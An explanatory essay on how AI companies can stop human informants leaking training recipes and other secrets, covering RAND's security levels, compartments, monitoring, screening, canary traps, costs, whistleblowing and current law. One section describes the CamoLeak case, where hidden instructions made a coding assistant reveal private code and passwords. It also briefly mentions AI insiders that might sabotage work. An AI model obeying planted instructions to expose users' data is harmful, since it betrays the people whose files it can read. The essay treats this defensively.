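Compartmentalization reduces how much each informant can give away, but not the number of informants. In a hypothetical company with 500 researchers and ten important secrets, if each researcher has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming an informant in any year, the chance that at least one will is about 39 percent. If every researcher knows all ten secrets, one informant can give them all away, and the company loses an average of 3.9 secrets a year.

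If the company instead divides the researchers into ten teams of 50, and each team knows one secret, the chance of an informant somewhere in the company is still 39 percent, but the average loss falls to about 0.5 secrets a year. In practice, researchers need to know more than one secret. If each needs three of the ten, the average loss is about 1.4 secrets a year, still well under half the original loss.

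These numbers are invented, and they rest on the assumptions that the secrets are equally valuable and that people don't share them across compartments. Such sharing is hard to prevent among colleagues who eat lunch together.

### Dr. Chen's question

In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting algorithmic secrets. Each level should stop attackers at the matching level of RAND's scale of operational capacity. ISL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and ISL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by leading states. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

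The study illustrates the levels with a hypothetical company where one team has developed a training recipe that needs much less computation than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no protection, Dr. Chen asks a colleague for the recipe. The colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. Any of these employees could describe the recipe to an outsider, and the company has no record of who has read it.

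At ISL1, the company has ordinary cybersecurity, such as encrypted messages and two-step login. This makes hacking harder, but Dr. Chen can still open the other team's documents and read the whole recipe. The system records her access, though this is little evidence of wrongdoing because every employee is allowed to open those documents.

ISL2 introduces an informal need-to-know rule. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe because Dr. Chen doesn't need it. The rule depends on managers' judgment, though, and a friend on the training team could still tell her the rest.

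ISL3 turns the informal rule into formal compartments with codewords, ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for Dr. Chen's. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join. A researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that logs every transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT. A spy who asked one team after another for material would trigger a series of such alerts.

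At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every computer in SUMMIT couldn't read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique marker, and her computer tags any document she creates from it.

At ISL5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point.

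A researcher on the training team is a more dangerous informant than Dr. Chen, whom the example follows. The table compares what each could tell an outsider from memory. The entries are inferences from the example.

| Level | Dr. Chen | A researcher on the training team |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The whole recipe | The whole recipe, and much of what other teams know |
| ISL1 | The whole recipe | The same |
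| ISL2 | The summary, and anything friends have told her | The recipe, and anything friends on other teams have told him |
| ISL3 | The summary, and some knowledge of who works on what | The recipe, and summaries from other teams |
| ISL4 | The same | The same |
| ISL5 | The summary | The recipe, and little about other teams' work |

The step from ISL1 to ISL2 changes what Dr. Chen could reveal more than any other, and it is one of the cheapest. From ISL2 upward, she receives roughly the same summary. The higher levels make it more certain that she receives nothing else, and they help a great deal against hackers, but they only slightly reduce what an informant who only talks could reveal.

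Dr. Chen needs the summary to decide which data her team should prioritize, and a rival could also use it for that purpose. A company can remove the techniques from such a summary, but if it removes everything useful, Dr. Chen can't do her job.

### Why file monitoring misses a conversation

Many of the measures at ISL3 and ISL4 monitor or restrict how staff copy and move files, so they don't detect a researcher who reads a document she is allowed to read, goes home and describes it to someone. Data-loss-prevention software checks for sensitive material being sent out of the company. Other tools stop staff from copying text into an unapproved program, taking screenshots or plugging in a USB drive. At ISL4, guards may also search people for drives and printouts as they leave a secure area.

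Software can also look for unusual behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend establishing what each user normally does and investigating departures from it, such as a sudden increase in the number of files someone opens. This could catch an informant who starts collecting other teams' secrets. It would probably miss one who passes on only what she works with every day, because her behaviour at the office wouldn't change.

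The strictest rule at ISL5 forbids staff to discuss protected secrets outside approved secure areas. But a company has no practical way to check what its researchers say to their friends, so the rule relies on their honesty or their fear of being caught.

### AI assistants that can read everything

AI assistants can undo compartmentalization without anyone meaning them to. A coding assistant works better when it can search all of a company's code and documents. But if it has broader access than its user, its answers can include material that the user isn't allowed to open. In the example, Dr. Chen might ask the assistant how to make training more efficient and receive part of ALPINE's recipe. She could then pass it on without having approached anyone in ALPINE.

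Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern. The study's closest real example is CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. Attackers could use hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal code and passwords from a victim's private files. That was an attack by outsiders, but it shows that other people can exploit an assistant's access.

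How easily a company can fix the problem depends on how the assistant gets the secret. If the assistant looks up documents when a user asks a question, the company can restrict it to documents that the user may read. If the company trained the assistant on the documents, the secret is in its weights, and permissions can't separate it out. The company would then need a different assistant for each compartment, or would need to leave the most sensitive documents out of the training data. The RAND study already recommends reviewing any use of algorithmic secrets as training data at ISL2, and at ISL4 it rules out coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

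An assistant has one advantage over a talkative colleague. The company can record every question and answer, so a researcher who used the assistant to explore other teams' work would leave evidence. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know the details of a training recipe. The company would then have fewer potential informants, but the AI systems would contain secrets from many compartments.

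### Making researchers harder to recruit

Security training is the simplest way to reduce the chance of recruitment. At ISL2, researchers learn that adversaries may try to get secrets out of them and how to avoid giving them away. The company also reminds departing employees of what they have agreed to keep secret. Training helps most against elicitation, where the researcher doesn't want to help the adversary, and won't deter someone who has already decided to sell a recipe.

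Screening aims to keep such people out. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose that every employee fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the two highest of the five grades, investigators would also interview the employee and people who know her. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a warning sign.

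Employees' obligations also increase with the grade. From the third grade, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also report their travel plans, and in the fifth they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The Google engineer whom a suspected spy approached at a New York gym reported her although no such rule required it, but another researcher might have been too embarrassed to do so.

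RAND's measures go further. At ISL4, researchers with access to the most sensitive secrets must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Staff need approval for some foreign trips and may work remotely only from approved offices. The company combines records of travel, building entries, unusual meetings and communications to look for signs of trouble. At ISL5, the company may ask researchers to live at or beside the secure site.

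These rules give strangers fewer chances to meet researchers and make it more likely that someone notices any meeting. They are less effective against people like the atomic spy Theodore Hall, who went looking for a Soviet agent himself.

### Making leaks traceable

A company can also try to make leaks traceable, for example by giving each person a slightly different copy of a document. If a copy leaks, the company can tell from its wording whose it was. Two possible wordings in each of ten places are enough for 1,024 different copies, or one for every employee of a fairly large company.

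Marked copies catch people who pass on documents, but not an informant who explains the contents in her own words, because paraphrasing removes the markers. To trace her, the company has to change something she would remember and repeat, as in a canary trap. For example, it might give three teams different values for a setting in the training recipe (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0) and then watch for one of them outside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include altered training recipes and parameter settings among their examples of such traps at ISL4.

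Canary traps have drawbacks in research. The false detail must be important enough for an informant to mention but harmless enough that colleagues don't ruin a training run by relying on it. Two researchers who compare notes may also discover that their versions differ and waste days finding out why. The trap also works only if the company sees the leaked version, which it won't if a rival uses the stolen recipe inside its own data centre and publishes nothing about it.

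Compartments make a leak easier to trace because fewer people could be the source. If 50 people knew a secret instead of 500, investigators have a tenth as many suspects. That might worry a potential informant even if the company has no other way to identify her. But the company must first learn that the secret has leaked.

### What secrecy costs

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes many of the costs in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which he wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks AI companies can't stop sophisticated states from stealing their systems, or could stop them only by slowing research too much. He disagrees but takes the costs seriously.

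Restricting who can reach a model or learn how it works slows research first, because fewer employees can contribute. Without compartments, Dr. Chen's question takes one message to answer, but at ISL5 it takes administrators, two researchers, a security officer and two couriers. If the summary raises a new question, she will have to start again. Many research questions lead to others, so the delays add up.

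Brundage warns that compartments would also put fewer "eyeballs" on research problems, which leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. A researcher on another team may recognise a bug because she fixed the same one last year, but only if she is allowed to see it. Secrecy made Soviet physicists repeat work whose results Soviet spies had already obtained, and teams within one AI company could likewise repeat each other's failed experiments.

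Protecting the weights can also hinder research. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows direct access to the weights only inside small enclaves, even for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside a model. The draft bans interactive coding there and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. Interpretability researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and trying something else, so the ban could turn minutes of work into days.

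Strict rules may also drive researchers away. Brundage says even fairly ordinary requirements, such as using a company phone, annoy employees. He worries that much stricter ones could send researchers to a nearby competitor or out of the country. Their departure would also harm security, because people who resign take what they know with them. A company that tightens its rules faster than its rivals could lose more secrets through departures than it protects from spies.

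The highest security levels intrude heavily on researchers' private lives. Researchers who must disclose their relationships are telling an employer what most people would tell only friends. Living beside a secure site and needing permission to travel is close to a military posting. Governments have long asked this of a few people in weapons programmes, but AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job without such conditions.

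### Who comes under suspicion

Screening for informants will mostly flag innocent people, because informants are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, five of whom are leaking secrets, and its screening flags 80 percent of informants and only 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag four informants and about 100 innocent people, so only about 4 percent of those flagged would be informants.

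Among innocent employees, rules about foreign contacts and travel fall hardest on those with family abroad, who may have to report ordinary phone calls home. Under ISL5, a company would restrict certain secrets to people cleared by a single country, such as "cleared U.S. persons", and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Brundage says that requiring clearances for everyone involved is not viable for American AI companies, because so many non-citizens are critical to their work.

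Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes and Theodore Hall were all American citizens. Family ties can matter, because a foreign government may find it easier to pressure someone whose parents live under its control. But a company that treated those ties as evidence of disloyalty would wrong many loyal employees and might make some of them less willing to report an attempt to recruit them.

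### Spies and whistleblowers

Monitoring software can have trouble telling a whistleblower from a passive insider. Both may read documents outside their usual work, talk to people outside the company and try to hide it. They differ in what they disclose, to whom and why, which software can't easily judge. An employee who thinks her company is hiding a dangerous result may therefore keep quiet if she knows the company analyses her messages.

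Compartments also keep employees from reporting problems they never learn about. If one team knows that a model failed a safety test and another knows that the company plans to release it, both may miss the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected ways to report security concerns at ISL2, but they focus on keeping secrets in and say little about how employees should raise concerns about the models themselves.

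Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and offers a choice of recipients. The company says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Sharing the reports that widely lets more people check the company's claims, but it also increases the number of people who could reveal sensitive information.

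Anthropic makes a similar compromise with its safety roadmap, which sets public goals for improving security and other protections. The public version omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's defences, but all full-time employees can read the complete version. Any of them, if recruited, could pass on the omitted details.

### Are the stricter levels worth it?

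The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought compartments were essential for protecting secrets, and they largely agreed on what the lower levels, ISL1 and ISL2, should contain. The study describes these two levels as good practice with little operational burden. ISL3 brings noticeable constraints but resembles what defence contractors and other regulated businesses already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works, and the company might need the government's help to reach them.

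Measures that would greatly reduce productivity were very controversial. Experts on both sides mostly accepted that strong security would slow work down and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity in a particular company.

As a rough example, suppose leaks would bring a competitor two months closer each year, and strict compartments would prevent half of that. The compartments would then save the company one month of its lead a year. Slowing its own research by one-twelfth, or about 8 percent, would set it back by a month a year, so the compartments protect its lead only if they slow research by less than that.

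Brundage gives a 50 percent slowdown as an example of what no company could accept. A company slowed that much would lose six months of progress a year. When he wrote, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that caused such a slowdown would destroy the lead it was supposed to protect.

The calculation changes if competitors accept the same rules, because none of them falls behind the others, though companies in countries without the rules would still catch up. The calculation also covers only a commercial lead. A government might accept a larger slowdown to protect a secret that makes weapons easier to build, even if the company's shareholders would not.

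Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too costly because they are so easy to remember and repeat. He would concentrate on protecting weights instead. He adds that secrets are valuable only because companies use them to make or run better weights, which they do on computers that governments can control fairly well. In his view, protecting the most capable weights therefore protects much of what matters.

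This argument is strongest when the recipient lacks computing power. A rival laboratory or a large state already has the computers and can use a stolen training recipe to make its own weights. Guarding the original weights does not prevent that. Controls on chip exports might, but a company cannot impose them.

Brundage is asking only which large projects companies and governments should pay for together, and he accepts that some secrets are probably worth protecting for a while. His position is compatible with ISL2 for most research and ISL3 for the few secrets that would help a competitor most. A company can lower the protection when a technique becomes public, which also keeps costs down.

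Better evidence about how much security measures slow research would help to settle the disagreement, and Anthropic has started to collect some. In February 2026 it planned a very small simulation of how its researchers would work under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. By May, early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier plans. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running real tasks in them to measure the loss of productivity. It hadn't focused on the physical security that would accompany them, and its update gave no figure for the loss. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

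### What Anthropic promises to protect

Some AI companies have frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what protections they will apply when they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

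In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the security goal as preventing theft of the model's weights. Until that month, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then changed a footnote to its policy so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. The standard was therefore not meant to stop a researcher working for a foreign intelligence agency, even one trying to steal the weights.

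Excluding such insiders was at least honest, since RAND's levels suggest that stopping an agent planted by a state takes far more than ordinary corporate security. But readers who saw that Anthropic had raised its security might not have realised that the insiders who are hardest to stop were excluded.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3's, but that promise alone doesn't require protection against the insiders whom ASL-3 left out. The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Under these recommendations, when AI can do the work of a company's researchers or greatly speeds up progress, developers should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not help even leading states cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require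 about the fourth of RAND's five security levels for weights.

At that point, the policy also recommends protection against malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. This is much broader than ASL-3, but it addresses a different danger, that employees will misuse a powerful model or secretly change it. A researcher who explains over dinner how the company trained the model has done neither. Anthropic clearly regards its training methods as secrets, since the policy lists them among the things Anthropic may remove from published reports, but its security recommendations are about access to models and theft of weights.

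One goal in Anthropic's roadmap could help against informants. By January 2027, the company wants to have complete, central records of its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. These searches might reveal a researcher who gathers material from many projects. But a record of nearly everything the company does would then be in one place, so the people and AI systems that can read it would need especially close supervision.

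The SL5 draft covers more than these commitments because it protects research and software as well as weights. This first version, by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It leaves some of the details that matter most for informants, including how to monitor staff, to a separate document.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, also focuses on weights. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This wording would cover a researcher who copies a model, but not one who describes the training recipe. The law lets companies omit trade secrets from what they publish, which protects their right to keep a recipe secret,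 but it doesn't specify how they should keep it secret.

SB 53 also forbids companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. An informant for a competitor doesn't have this protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A short deadline is useful after a break-in, when the company knows something has happened, but it makes little difference when a researcher reveals something in a conversation that the company may not discover for years.

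Anthropic (2026) has proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A similar rule for secrets would be harder to write. Weights are a particular file, and an investigator can establish whether a copy has left. For secrets, lawmakers would have to specify how valuable the secret must be, how much of it an outsider must learn, and how a company should tell a leak from an independent discovery.

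In October 2026 China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Export rules of this kind work best on companies, which apply for licences and keep records of what they sell, and less well on a researcher who secretly tells a foreign competitor how to train a model without applying for a licence.
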